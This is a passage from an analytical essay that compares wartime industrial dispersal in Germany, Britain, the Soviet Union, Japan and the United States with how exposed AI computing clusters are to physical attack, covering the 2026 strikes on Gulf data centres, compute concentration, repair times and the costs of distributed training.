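After that, most prisoners moved into barracks and the death rate fell. Between 5,000 and 6,000 prisoners worked on the assembly lines in two 12-hour shifts alongside 2,000 to 3,000 German civilians. In June 1944 the directors had to issue a confidential order forbidding the civilians to beat prisoners or stab them with sharp tools. The SS hanged prisoners for sabotage, often with little proof.

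By March 1945 the Mittelbau camp system, which had grown up around the Mittelwerk, held about 40,000 prisoners. Only a small share worked on the assembly lines, and the great majority were digging tunnels or building for other projects. The Mittelbau-Dora Memorial's *Mittelbau Subcamps Information and Memorial Site* counts 39 subcamps and notes that hardly any of the underground facilities were finished. Nordhausen im NS's *Mittelbau-Dora Concentration Camp* says that more than 60,000 people were deported to the camps and at least a third of them died. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum gives a total of more than 20,000 deaths, or more than three for every V-2, including over 8,000 during the evacuations of April 1945.

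The Mittelwerk began assembling rockets about four months after the first prisoners arrived, far faster than Messerschmitt managed at Kematen. But much of the digging was already complete, and the SS drove the prisoners without regard for whether they lived. The Mittelwerk's speed is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a government could lawfully put a factory underground.

### Why the Germans brought production back together

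Reconcentration means bringing dispersed production back together in protected sites. Göring gave badly matched parts from dispersed sites as one reason for it. Dispersal had also spread managers and inspectors too thinly.

Longer production runs were another attraction of putting all the work in one plant. Rickhey estimated that the hundredth V-2 from the Mittelwerk took 17,000 man-hours and the thousandth 7,500. These are a director's estimates of his own factory, but by his figures, if ten separate plants had each built a hundred rockets and learned nothing from one another, the last rocket from each would still have taken 17,000 hours.

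The Survey wrote that dispersal went into reverse largely after transport failed. That is true of the most ambitious schemes, but the moves to the Mittelwerk and Neckarelz began while the railways were still working well, so the first motive was protection from bombs. The transport crisis then gave planners a second reason, because only a plant that did most of its own work could manage with fewer trains. This applied to the forest factories as well as to the scattered workshops.

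Messerschmitt planned to build the Me 262 entirely underground at Kahla and Kamsdorf, near Weimar. The complex was to be Germany's largest underground production site, starting production in March 1945 and reaching 1,000 aircraft a month by the end of the year. The firm had installed the tools, but the plant had barely started work when the war ended.

The High Command saw the trouble with both dispersed and underground plants and decided that much of the industry would eventually have to move into bunkers above ground. Its model was the submarine pen, whose 12-foot concrete roof Allied bombs had failed to penetrate. The new bunkers were to be domes about 80 feet high, with three or four storeys inside and concrete 20 to 30 feet thick, curved to deflect bombs. Each would have about a million square feet of floor space, equal to 13 of the separate buildings that the Air Ministry had allowed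 before the war.

Construction of bunkers began at Kaufering and Mühldorf in Bavaria, and the government planned three more. The work needed huge amounts of steel and cement, which were scarce by then, and both bunkers were only about half finished when the war ended.

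## Dispersal before and after attack: Britain, the Soviet Union, Japan and the United States

Other countries, like Germany, dispersed their industry late. Britain scattered its Spitfire production after German bombers wrecked the main factory in September 1940. The Soviet Union moved more than 1,500 plants eastward after the German army invaded, and Japan began to disperse its aircraft industry in the autumn of 1944, as American bombers came within range. The United States adopted a dispersal policy in 1951, before anyone had bombed its industry, but the policy exempted existing factories and had little effect.

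Dispersal is planned when a government or firm builds it in before any attack, and forced when firms move in haste after attacks have begun.

The German figures may explain why governments put off dispersal. If dispersal cuts output per worker by about a sixth, as Frydag's estimate implies, an industry that disperses in advance loses about two months' production every year. The German aircraft industry also lost about two months' production to the raids of February 1944. Dispersing a year ahead would therefore save as much output as it lost only if raids that heavy were certain to come during the year and dispersal prevented all the damage. A government that put the chance of such raids at one in four would expect to lose four times as much output as it saved.

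That calculation applies to splitting up a working factory. A government that needs more capacity anyway can build the new plant somewhere else and lose much less efficiency. Britain did this before the war.

### Britain's second Spitfire factory

From 1936 the British government paid for shadow factories, which firms from other industries, chiefly car makers, managed on its behalf. Their main purpose was to increase output. Ritchie's *British Military Aircraft Production, 1935-41* describes a 1938 programme to give Britain the capacity to build 2,000 aircraft a month by the end of 1941. The shadow factories were themselves large and concentrated, but some of them provided a second production site for an important aircraft or engine. The Air Ministry also duplicated its sources of components in case bombers hit one. In November 1939 it asked Vickers-Armstrong, which owned the Spitfire's maker,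 Supermarine, to double output to 100 a month, and the company found second suppliers for its subcontracted parts.

The second Spitfire factory, at Castle Bromwich near Birmingham, was badly delayed under the Nuffield car group. On 20 May 1940 Lord Beaverbrook, the new Minister of Aircraft Production, told Vickers-Armstrong to take it over. The company found the tooling incomplete and the machine shop in chaos, and ordered 24 more jigs for the wings alone.

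Four months later German bombers wrecked Supermarine's two works in Southampton. Two daylight raids killed 110 people, according to Southampton City Council's *The Spitfire connection*. Supermarine had expected an attack and, according to Spitfire Makers' *Spitfire Production Sites*, had already started to requisition premises. It had also moved some spare jigs to two local garages. Most of the jigs were still in the works when the heaviest raid came on 26 September, but Battle of Britain 1940's *Thursday 26 September 1940* reports that few were damaged. As in Germany, the bombs damaged the buildings more than the tools.

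Beaverbrook ordered the firm to abandon both works, and it moved into laundries, garages and bus stations around Southampton and into towns as far away as Reading and Trowbridge. Ten weeks after the raids, according to the Cotswold Journal, the authorities requisitioned Hursley Park, a country house near Winchester, as the hub of the programme.

The Southampton factories delivered an average of 121 Spitfires a month from July to September and 59 from October to December. Ritchie writes that the attack and its consequences virtually halved Supermarine's output until March 1941. The workforce fell from 3,660 to 3,079, many of those who remained were clearing up, and the firm had great difficulty transferring skilled men to the new sites.

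Castle Bromwich raised its deliveries over the same period from 39 a month to 76. Combined deliveries from Southampton and Castle Bromwich therefore fell 16 percent, from 160 a month in the summer to 135 at the end of the year. Castle Bromwich was expanding anyway, so its growth did not reduce the number of Spitfires lost to the raids, about 60 a month. But it kept new fighters arriving while Southampton recovered.

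Richard Hall gives a much milder account in *Chattis Hill*, an article on one of the dispersal sites. He says that deliveries slowed for about three weeks and that this did no real harm, because the RAF's storage units had aircraft in reserve. Three weeks cannot be right for the factories if Ritchie's figures are correct, but the squadrons may well have noticed little. Besides the reserves, they had repaired aircraft, which made up nearly 40 percent of the Spitfires and Hurricanes that reached the RAF in August and September.

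After the Southampton raids, Beaverbrook made dispersal a general policy, and by December 1941 dispersed factories had 23 percent of the airframe industry's productive floor space. Ritchie judges that this made the industry virtually immune to air attack. That may be true, but most of the German bomber force had left for the Soviet front by the summer of 1941, so the policy never had a severe test.

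The new premises and equipment cost £11 million, as much as the Air Ministry had approved for all its shadow factories from March 1936 to December 1938. Dispersal also needed more people who did not build aircraft themselves. At the Vickers-Armstrong factory in Weybridge, the total workforce grew by 67 percent between 1940 and 1943, while the number of production workers grew by only 35 percent. The number of employees per production worker therefore rose by 24 percent, close to the extra 20 percent that Frydag estimated for Germany, although other changes over those three years must account for some of the rise.

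Duplicate suppliers also created problems. They needed more small tools, which were scarce, and they tended to take on parts for several types of aircraft at once. Parts did not always reach the factories that needed them. In May 1941 the aircraft firm Fairey was short of a Beaufighter part that two factories owned by Bristol, the aircraft's designer, had plenty of.

The aircraft industry's total output, measured by the weight of aircraft delivered, fell by 12 percent between the third and fourth quarters of 1940 and passed its earlier level in the first quarter of 1941. Bombing and dispersal caused only part of the fall. To build as many fighters as possible in the summer, factories had used up stocks of material and worked very long hours, and they could not keep doing either. The Air Ministry had also predicted in 1939 that deliveries would drop around then as firms moved on to heavier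 aircraft.

### The Soviet evacuation

In 1941 the Soviet Union mostly relocated its industry rather than dispersing it. Relocation moves a factory somewhere safer but can leave it as concentrated as before. Focke-Wulf's move east from Bremen was also a relocation. Soviet factories faced capture as well as bombing. If managers had dispersed a Kiev plant among workshops in the nearby countryside, the German army would have captured the workshops.

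Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943* gives the usual total of 1,523 large defence enterprises evacuated, mainly to the Urals, western Siberia and Central Asia. About 1,350 of them moved in the first wave, from late June to the end of December 1941. A second wave followed the German advance in the summer and autumn of 1942. VVS Air War's *The Evacuation of the Soviet Aviation Industry in 1941* (2016) reports that hundreds of the plants made aircraft or engines, and that an estimated 10 million workers went with the factories. Records of the people evacuated are much poorer than records of the plants, and estimates of the number of civilian evacuees range from 17 to 25 million.

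The Soviet government had no comprehensive evacuation plan when the war began, and most defence plants did not start moving until October. Some then moved very quickly. *Soviet Industry*, a newspaper report of 30 October 1941, describes a big plant that left Kiev within three days of the order, arrived with its staff and started work again. The correspondent visited this plant and another evacuated from Leningrad, and reported that both were producing more than before. The report served the Soviet government's interests, and the two factories that a foreign journalist was allowed to see were probably among the most successful.

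Nikolai Voznesensky, who ran Soviet state planning, wrote after the war that total industrial output fell by more than half between June and November 1941, stopped falling in December and began to rise steeply in March 1942. His figures do not separate the output lost because factories were being moved from the output lost because the Germans had overrun many of the country's mines, steelworks and power stations.

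The evacuated plants needed power, steel and railways when they arrived, and many of these already existed in the Urals. The Soviet government had built new industrial zones there in the 1930s, beyond the reach of German bombers. *The southern Urals as a touchstone for Soviet wartime performance* notes that British and American military attachés in Moscow, who predicted a rapid German victory, had badly underestimated this industry. The evacuation was improvised, but it depended on a decade of investment in the regions that received the plants.

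### Japan's half-finished dispersal

Japan raised its aircraft output from about 700 a month in the summer of 1942 to a peak of 2,572 in September 1944. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that it did so with little of the unused factory capacity that had helped Germany. American bombers began their main offensive against the home islands from the Mariana Islands in November 1944.

The early raids on Japan were small. Before 9 March 1945 the bombers dropped only 7,180 tons, less than the Americans had dropped on Germany in one week of February 1944. They flew at about 30,000 feet, and fewer than a tenth of their bombs landed in the target areas. But they concentrated on aircraft-engine plants, and the United States Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that they hit the main ones often enough to convince the Japanese that all of them would eventually be destroyed. This led to a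 "wholesale and hasty" dispersal.

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Kawanishi Aircraft Co* (1947) documents one firm's experience in detail. Kawanishi was Japan's tenth-largest aircraft maker and built naval fighters and flying boats in four plants near Osaka and Kobe, all within 40 miles of one another. It began to disperse the largest plant in October 1944 and the others early in 1945. The first heavy raid on any of the four came on 11 May 1945, seven months after dispersal began.

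By the end of the war it had moved, or planned to move, into 32 main sites, including tunnels, schools, woollen mills, department-store basements and the space under elevated railways. The plant that machined parts and built gun turrets for the other three plants was to be split among 13 of these sites.

Kawanishi officials estimated that dispersal had reduced production by 20 percent, although the programme was only about half complete. Transport was the main bottleneck. Every kind of factory was moving at the same time, and there were too few lorries to make up for overloaded railways. When a Kawanishi workshop stopped making a part during its move, the firm often could not buy the part elsewhere because the subcontractor was moving too. Some new sites were isolated, and finding housing there for workers and their families delayed production further.

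The 20 percent figure comes from the company's managers and excludes bomb damage to the plants. That damage came late, in the raids of May to August 1945, which wrecked or severely damaged 36 percent of the four plants' floor space. The attack of 23 July destroyed 80 percent of the parts plant.

The 20 percent cannot be applied to the whole Japanese aircraft industry, because shipping losses were cutting off its materials at the same time. Imports of bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, fell from 136,000 tons in the second quarter of 1944 to 30,000 in the third, and only 3,000 tons remained in stock. Even a dispersed aircraft plant that ran smoothly would therefore have run short of aluminium. The Survey estimated that, without any bombing of cities or factories, the blockade would have cut Japan's war production by 40 to 50 percent from its 1944 peak by August 1945.

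### American policy after 1945

The Survey's staff went on from Germany to Japan. Their 1946 report noted that Hiroshima's big factories, on the edge of the city, had escaped serious damage, and it recommended a partial dispersal of American centres of activity. Architects had written about the danger to cities even earlier. Panigyrakis, in *Architects and the Atomic Age*, cites a December 1945 article in which Alfred Caldwell wrote that the atomic bomb had made cities "the most dangerous place in the world".

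Little happened until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949 and the Korean War began in June 1950. In *Statement of Policy on Industrial Dispersion*, Truman (1951) gave both as reasons to act. He added that American firms had been spending about 18 billion dollars a year on new plants and equipment, largely in areas that were already highly industrialised. But he warned that dispersal must not cripple the efficiency of established industry, "lest the remedy become worse than the ill". The policy therefore applied mainly to new and expanding plants.

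The government offered companies that chose dispersed sites a better chance of getting defence contracts, emergency loans, scarce building materials and certificates of necessity, which let them write off the cost of a plant against tax more quickly. A dispersed site meant one 10 to 20 miles from any dense industrial or residential area. To apply, a company had to submit a map, which local planners drew up from census figures and lists of factories, showing the likely target zones in its region. Galison notes that the government's guidance also advised choosing sites with more than one transport link and alternative sources of power. Transport and power were two of the weaknesses that bombing had exposed in Germany's dispersed industry.

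Charles Wilson, the official in charge of mobilisation, told industrialists at a 1951 briefing on the policy in Washington that a man who had bombed German industry had convinced him that a distance of 10 or 20 miles was reasonably safe. The planners sometimes got the German evidence wrong. Galison quotes a 1955 article in *Chemical and Engineering News* by Neil Hurley, who wrongly claimed that the Survey had found German industry paralysed after the raids on Schweinfurt. Hurley warned that the United States had "many Schweinfurts".

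Congress had just rejected a stronger version of the policy. According to TIME's *Spread Out*, members from New England, the Middle Atlantic states and the Great Lakes had defeated an amendment by Albert Rains, a congressman from Alabama, meant to force new defence plants into less populated inland areas. They saw Truman's order as a way round their vote. Senator Theodore Green of Rhode Island, a Democrat like Truman, also argued that compact industrial areas were easier to defend than scattered plants. Truman replied on 23 August 1951 that his programme had nothing to do with Rains's amendment and would move no existing plant. It only encouraged firms to put new defence plants a few miles apart (Truman Library, *The President's News Conference*, 1951).

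Dispersing factories by a few miles became less useful once the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs. In 1954 Admiral Ben Moreell, the chairman of a steel company, calculated that ten of these bombs could destroy three-quarters of American steelmaking capacity. He wanted to disperse a quarter of that capacity and estimated that this would cost about 10 billion dollars for steel alone.

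By mid-1955 projects worth $30 billion had qualified for tax relief, and by 1956 the government had approved 58 local dispersal surveys. These figures measure applications that met the standard, and many of the plants might have gone to the edge of a city anyway, because land there was cheaper and there was room for long single-storey buildings. TIME's *Better Defense and Better Business* reported that the Pentagon was deeply worried by the lack of progress, and that 15 accurate hydrogen bombs could destroy two-fifths of American industrial capacity.

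In 1956 Congress amended the Defense Production Act to encourage dispersal, according to legislative notes reproduced on CustomsMobile. It made little difference. Ptak (2015) quotes a 1960 congressional hearing: "there is no active program of dispersion". *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a later report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found no directed policy of decentralisation in the United States and little evidence of one in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government had once moved 1,523 plants out of danger, but it later built a truck and car works the size of Manhattan at Kama River, which made about a fifth of the country's motor vehicles.

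Galison argues that the policy mattered in other ways, by teaching officials and businessmen to see their own towns as targets and by giving suburban growth a patriotic justification and a good deal of money. He acknowledges that housing shortages, land prices and racial tension were already driving people and firms out of the cities. *Disaster and decentralization*, an article on American cities in the Cold War, also finds that atomic planning contributed to suburbanisation in "subtle yet pervasive ways".

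Singer (2023), in a dissertation on civil defence in Baltimore from 1950 to 1964, argues that civil defence there began as a policy for preserving cities and turned against them, partly because people and industry were already leaving. Policy and suburban growth probably influenced each other. But if the suburbs were growing anyway, a new factory outside Boston or Detroit is weak evidence that the dispersal policy worked.

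### Whether planning helped

Existing capacity elsewhere protected output more than dispersal plans did. Britain had Castle Bromwich, the Soviet Union had the industrial zones of the Urals, and Germany had plants that worked only one shift. None of them had created this capacity mainly as a defence against bombing, and it would have been useful even if no bombs had fallen. Japan had little spare capacity, so Kawanishi lost production whenever it closed one workshop to open another.

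Preparing to move gave less protection. Supermarine had requisitioned premises and moved some jigs before the raids, but its output halved for about six months. Kawanishi had a seven-month head start and did not finish its move. Both firms struggled to get workers to the new sites. The Soviet and German governments had less trouble because they ordered people to move. A government that could not do this would need to allow for longer delays.

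The cases give conflicting evidence about how much protection dispersal gives. Ritchie's description of the British industry as virtually immune is based on a period when few bombers came. The Soviet plants were out of range, and Japan surrendered before it had finished dispersing. Only Germany's dispersed factories operated through months of heavy bombing, and most survived until the railways failed.

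## What an attack on a large AI cluster would destroy

Destroying the largest AI site would remove at most about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, but it could remove a fifth to a third of one company's. The company would lose equipment worth tens of billions of dollars and months of computing. It would keep the model it was training if it had sent a recent checkpoint to another city, and it could finish training on chips it normally uses for other work.

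The closest thing to such an attack so far is the series of Iranian strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf that began in March 2026. Six months later Amazon had still not restored the sites.

### The Gulf strikes of 2026

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at American bases and civilian infrastructure across the Middle East. On 1 March, drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Debris from another strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes this as the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure.

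AWS groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into availability zones, separate sites that can take over from one another after a fire or power cut. The UAE region had three zones. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the strikes knocked out two of them at once and impaired one zone in Bahrain, so backup plans that allowed for the loss of only one zone failed. On the first day, 404 Media, a technology news site, counted around 60 AWS services down in the region. Banks and payment companies lost service. AWS reported structural damage, interrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

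Drones hit the Bahrain site again a few weeks later, and Tom's Hardware reported that a strike in early April left several zones "hard down". An attack that month also damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and Iran then named eighteen technology companies as legitimate targets, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. Some months after the first strikes, cruise missiles hit the Bahrain site, and Iranian state media said the missiles had destroyed it.

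Amazon's recovery forecasts worsened. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that on 3 March the company expected a "prolonged" recovery. On 30 April it expected repairs to take several more months, and Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that 37 services in the UAE were still disrupted. On 15 September, 198 days after the first strikes, Amazon said it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE (Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026)). It was replacing the equipment but gave no date for reopening.

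These were cloud sites and are not known to have been training frontier models. Their slow recovery is also an imperfect guide to repair times, because Amazon had little reason to install expensive new equipment while Iran might strike again. The Germans had four quiet months to rebuild Schweinfurt after October 1943, but the Bahrain site had no such period early on.

### How concentrated AI computing is

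Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The table shows Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power at the largest site each developer was using at the end of 2025, divided by the developer's total from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | Total in use | Largest site | Share at that site |
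|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Fairwater Atlanta, 370,000, shared with Microsoft | Up to 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | New Albany, 210,000 | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | New Carlisle, 470,000 | 39% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Temple, 170,000 | 17% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, 280,000 each | 46% each |

Anthropic's share was about two-fifths, almost the same as Schweinfurt's share of Germany's bearing supply. The totals are rough, and Anthropic's share could be from 27 to 56 percent based on Epoch AI's range for the company. SpaceXAI was the most exposed, because it had about nine-tenths of its computing power at two sites in Tennessee.

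Anthropic has since become less dependent on New Carlisle, which has 1.04 gigawatts. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Measured AI, a newsletter on data-centre construction, projects that Anthropic will have 5 gigawatts in total this year. Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reports that OpenAI, a rival that would benefit from a low figure, told its investors to expect 3 to 4 gigawatts. On these estimates, New Carlisle would account for 21 to 35 percent of Anthropic's capacity. The lower end rises to about 28 percent if the 5 gigawatts includes power for cooling and other overheads, which New Carlisle's figure excludes.

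A whole country is much less exposed. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Colossus 2, the largest site by computing power, should have reached about 1.1 million in July 2026, or 5.4 percent of that total, and the total has grown since. Most data-centre capacity is in the United States, so one American site holds at most roughly a tenth of the country's AI computing. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that 13 large American sites together held about 15 percent of the world total, whereas 13 synthetic plants supplied almost all of Germany's aviation gasoline in 1944.

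China's biggest sites are smaller. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. A small country that builds one giant campus could have its compute far more concentrated than the United States or China. The UAE was planning a 5-gigawatt complex, and OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of it. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* notes that OpenAI had signed no lease by September 2026, more than a year after the announcement.

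### How long repairs would take

A damaged site can reopen only when the last part it needs has arrived. A hall full of chips is more delicate than a German machine shop was, because smoke and water can ruin equipment that the explosion did not damage.

Chips make up most of the cost of a site. Parekh puts the cost of a gigawatt, including buildings, power and networking, at $50 billion or more. Advanced chips take several months to make, and other buyers have usually ordered them long in advance. A company with enough money or government backing could take chips meant for another site, but that would delay the other site. Speer's commissioner similarly delayed other work when he requisitioned men and materials for Schweinfurt.

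The transformers that reduce the voltage of power from the grid can take longer to replace than the chips. Manufacturers build the large ones to order, and American buyers in the mid-2020s commonly waited two to four years. Waits for big gas turbines, which some sites use to make their own electricity, were at least as long. Large diesel backup generators took a year or more. An operator with spares, or with another site still under construction, could avoid much of the wait. The Modern War Institute points out that data centres depend on local power, water and data lines, so a site can stop working even if its buildings are undamaged.

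Cooling plant is quicker to build. Epoch AI has tracked Colossus 2 through satellite images. A large array of fans for cooling its first building did not exist in October 2025, looked almost complete on 13 January 2026, and was running by 6 April. The work took up to six months, at a site where contractors and cranes were already present. Parekh reports that Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, says the prefabricated units it now ships halve installation time.

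The fastest known construction of a whole cluster is Colossus 1, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) built in 122 days (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025). The company started with an empty factory building. The largest sites take longer, up to two years from bare land. After an attack, the operator would still have the land, the permits and probably some of the power lines. Rebuilding a gigawatt site in six months therefore looks optimistic, and a year or more seems likely if the large transformers were destroyed and there are no spares.

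### Switching chips from other work

German aircraft firms replaced lost output by adding shifts at factories that had been running only one. AI chips already run day and night, but much of their work is less urgent than a large training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing about equally in 2025 between serving customers and research, which includes training. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. A company could therefore stop some experiments and use those chips for the interrupted run.

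Taking chips from customers costs more. Parekh reports that investors and analysts estimate a Louisiana campus with 245 megawatts of usable computing could bring Anthropic an extra $1.3 billion a month if it only served customers. That is about $5.3 billion a month per gigawatt. The company would probably cut experiments first. It has plenty to cut, since it expected to spend more than twice as much on training this year as on serving customers.

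A government could also requisition chips from companies other than the one that had lost its site, much as Speer's ministry could have taken bearings from trucks for its tanks. The five developers in the table above used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or roughly 30 percent of the total sold by then. Cloud customers, other technology firms and other countries, including China, had the rest. But requisitioned chips would already be in use, and their users would lose whatever they had been doing with them.

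Chips are also less interchangeable than a total count suggests. Anthropic runs its work on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), the company spent years building software that assigns each job to suitable chips across its suppliers. Anthropic says this reduces its dependence on any one of them. Starting a new job on a different type of chip is much easier than moving a half-finished training run to one, because engineers tune the code for a large run to the chips and network it uses. As with the German bearings, the national total could look sufficient while one user was short of the type it needed.

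### What a company can store

Germany had six to eight weeks' supply of bearings when bombers attacked Schweinfurt. Computing cannot be stockpiled, because the hours a chip sits idle are lost and a company cannot run its chips faster beforehand to build up a reserve.

The results of computing, unlike a half-built Messerschmitt, are easy to copy and store. A checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights takes up about 12 terabytes, at three four-byte numbers per weight. A one-terabit-per-second line could send it to another city in 96 seconds, and storing it there would cost a few hundred dollars a month at ordinary cloud prices. If the operator sent a copy every hour, an attack would destroy about an hour of a training run that might last three months.

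Copies of data have to be far enough apart, because an enemy that can hit one building in a city can usually hit its neighbour. A copy in a zone a short drive away protects against a fire, but may not survive such an attack. Amazon concluded in September that it could not restore data that some AWS customers in the Gulf had kept only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) calls the loss permanent. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Amazon as saying that most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data that they could still reach.

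Every extra copy of a model also gives thieves another place to steal it from, so developers have a reason to keep few. Two or three well-guarded copies in distant cities would be enough to survive an attack on one site. Destroying a cluster would slow a company's work on its next model, but its finished models would survive and it could go on serving customers from its remaining sites.

### A worked example

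Suppose a company has 5 gigawatts of computing, and an attack destroys a 1-gigawatt site halfway through a 90-day training run that was using all of it. The company has a recent checkpoint elsewhere and needs a week to restart. The run still needs 45 days of work at 1 gigawatt. If the company can put *p* gigawatts on it, and speed rises in proportion to power, the work takes 45 ÷ *p* days. The delay in days is:

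7 + 45 ÷ *p* − 45

| Chips switched to the run | Days to finish the remaining work | Delay to the run |
|---|---|---|
| None, site rebuilt in a year | 45 after reopening | About 12 months |
| None, site rebuilt in six months | 45 after reopening | About 6 months |
| 0.25 gigawatts | 180 | 142 days |
| 0.5 gigawatts | 90 | 52 days |
| 0.8 gigawatts | 56 | 18 days |
| 1 gigawatt | 45 | 7 days |

Switching a full gigawatt to the run cuts the delay from six months to a week, but leaves the company's other work with 3 gigawatts instead of 4 until the run finishes. The row for 0.8 gigawatts is the case where the company spreads the loss evenly and cuts everything by a fifth.

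The shortage test used for Schweinfurt gives the total loss. The site had one-fifth of the company's computing and was out of action for six months, so the company lost 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 months of its total computing. Germany covered its smaller loss of bearings from stock, but the AI company cannot recover the lost computing and can only choose which work to give up, presumably the least valuable.

New capacity would replace some of the loss. Measured AI projects that Anthropic will grow from 5 gigawatts this year to 9.5 in 2027, an average increase of 0.375 gigawatts a month. At that rate, losing a gigawatt would set it back a little under three months, provided that deliveries continued and nobody attacked the new sites.

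The most doubtful assumption is that the company has a spare gigawatt in one place. Most of its other chips would be at smaller sites, and a run spread across several sites would be slower than the formula implies. Epoch AI projected that New Carlisle would have about 820,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026. Madison, another Amazon site that Anthropic uses, was due to reach 510,000 in September. If Anthropic moved a run that had filled New Carlisle to Madison alone, the run would have 62 percent of the computing power, and the delay would be about five weeks.

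The example is otherwise close to the worst case for a single attack, because a run does not have to fill a whole site. A run that used only 300 megawatts could move to any of several other sites. A gigawatt campus also has more than one building, and a few drones might not shut them all down.

Repeated attacks would change the result. If the company lost three such sites, it would have 2 gigawatts left, and a full gigawatt for the run would take half of that. Iran attacked Bahrain more than once, and Allied bombers attacked Leuna repeatedly.

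### Chip factories and ball bearings

The factories that make AI chips fit the definition of a chokepoint better than the sites that use them. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design their own chips, but TSMC makes the great majority of them, mostly in Taiwan. Production is more concentrated than it was at Schweinfurt, and almost every American developer depends on it. Renting from several cloud companies protects Anthropic against losing a site or a dispute with a supplier, but most of the chips it rents still come from TSMC.

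Other firms could not quickly take over the work, because engineers design a chip for one manufacturer's process and moving it to another can take a year or more. By contrast, German plants that had escaped bombing could make many of the same bearings as Schweinfurt.

Rebuilding a chip factory would take much longer than rebuilding the bearing works at Schweinfurt, where output was back to its old level in about a year despite further raids. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. It builds faster in Taiwan, and a government in an emergency would quickly settle the kinds of permits and disputes that delayed the American plant. But the most advanced chips need lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes, and it ships a few dozen a year. Like a synthetic oil plant, and unlike a bearing works, a chip factory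 depends on equipment that is hard to replace.

Existing AI chips would last much longer without new production than Germany's fighter force would have. Rostow's unit estimated that the fighter force would have lasted about three months without new aircraft. If a tenth of the working AI chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would still be working after six and a half years. Bombing the chip factories would leave every existing cluster running.

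It would stop the growth, though, and the leading companies added most of their computing power recently. OpenAI's rose from an estimated 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later, so nearly four-fifths of the total was new that year. If deliveries to Anthropic ended now, it would finish 2027 with about 5 gigawatts instead of the projected 9.5, a shortfall more than four times as large as the loss of a gigawatt site. The shortfall would develop gradually, because chips already in packaging plants and warehouses would keep arriving for some months, as stored bearings did in 1943.

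Losing the factories would also make clusters much harder to replace. The six-month estimate for rebuilding a site assumes that its owner can buy or divert a million H100-equivalents. Without new production, the owner would have to get those chips from other users, and the country as a whole would permanently lose the bombed site's computing capacity.

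## What dispersal would cost in training speed

With enough dedicated fibre, a company could probably train a large model across ten distant sites in about 5 percent more time than at one. Over lower-bandwidth lines, training might take up to 60 percent longer, and with a hundred separate sites it could take more than twice as long. These are estimates, because experiments comparing dispersed with ordinary training have used models about a hundred times smaller than the largest.

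Dispersing a training run slows it because chips sit idle while they wait for data from other sites. Engineers can reduce the waiting by letting each site train independently for a while, but the sites' copies of the model then diverge, and each unit of computation improves the model less. The company also has to spend time and money building many sites instead of one.

### Synchronising at every step

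Conventional training has to send a correction between sites at the end of every step. For a trillion-weight model, that correction is two terabytes, or 16 terabits. If a step takes five seconds of computing, a line between two sites would have to carry 3.2 terabits per second to deliver one correction per step.

That would not keep the chips busy, because most of a correction does not exist until the computing is nearly finished. If the chips wait for the whole transfer, a line of that size doubles the length of the run:

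| Line between two sites | Time per exchange | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabit per second | 16 seconds | 4.2 times as long |
| 3.2 terabits per second | 5 seconds | Twice as long |
| 16 terabits per second | 1 second | 20 percent longer |
| 64 terabits per second | 0.25 seconds | 5 percent longer |

A company can buy lines this large. In 2025 Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* described a 10-gigawatt training run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power station with spare capacity and joined by a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre. The model would have 72 trillion weights, so each link would need to carry 6,000 terabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Each exchange of data between the sites would take about 220 milliseconds, including 24 milliseconds for the signal to cover the distance. With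 training steps of about five seconds, a 100-day run would last at most five days longer.

Epoch AI estimated that this network would cost $410 million, mostly for laying the cable. That is about 0.5 percent of its $90 billion estimate for building the data centres, and less than 0.2 percent of the total once $150 billion of servers is included. Nobody has built the network. The 5 percent estimate assumes that no data moves while the chips are computing, which is pessimistic, and that every site and link keeps working, which is optimistic.

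Companies already do this on a smaller scale. Google split the training of its Gemini 2.5 model among nearby data-centre buildings, and Epoch AI reports that Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-weight model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

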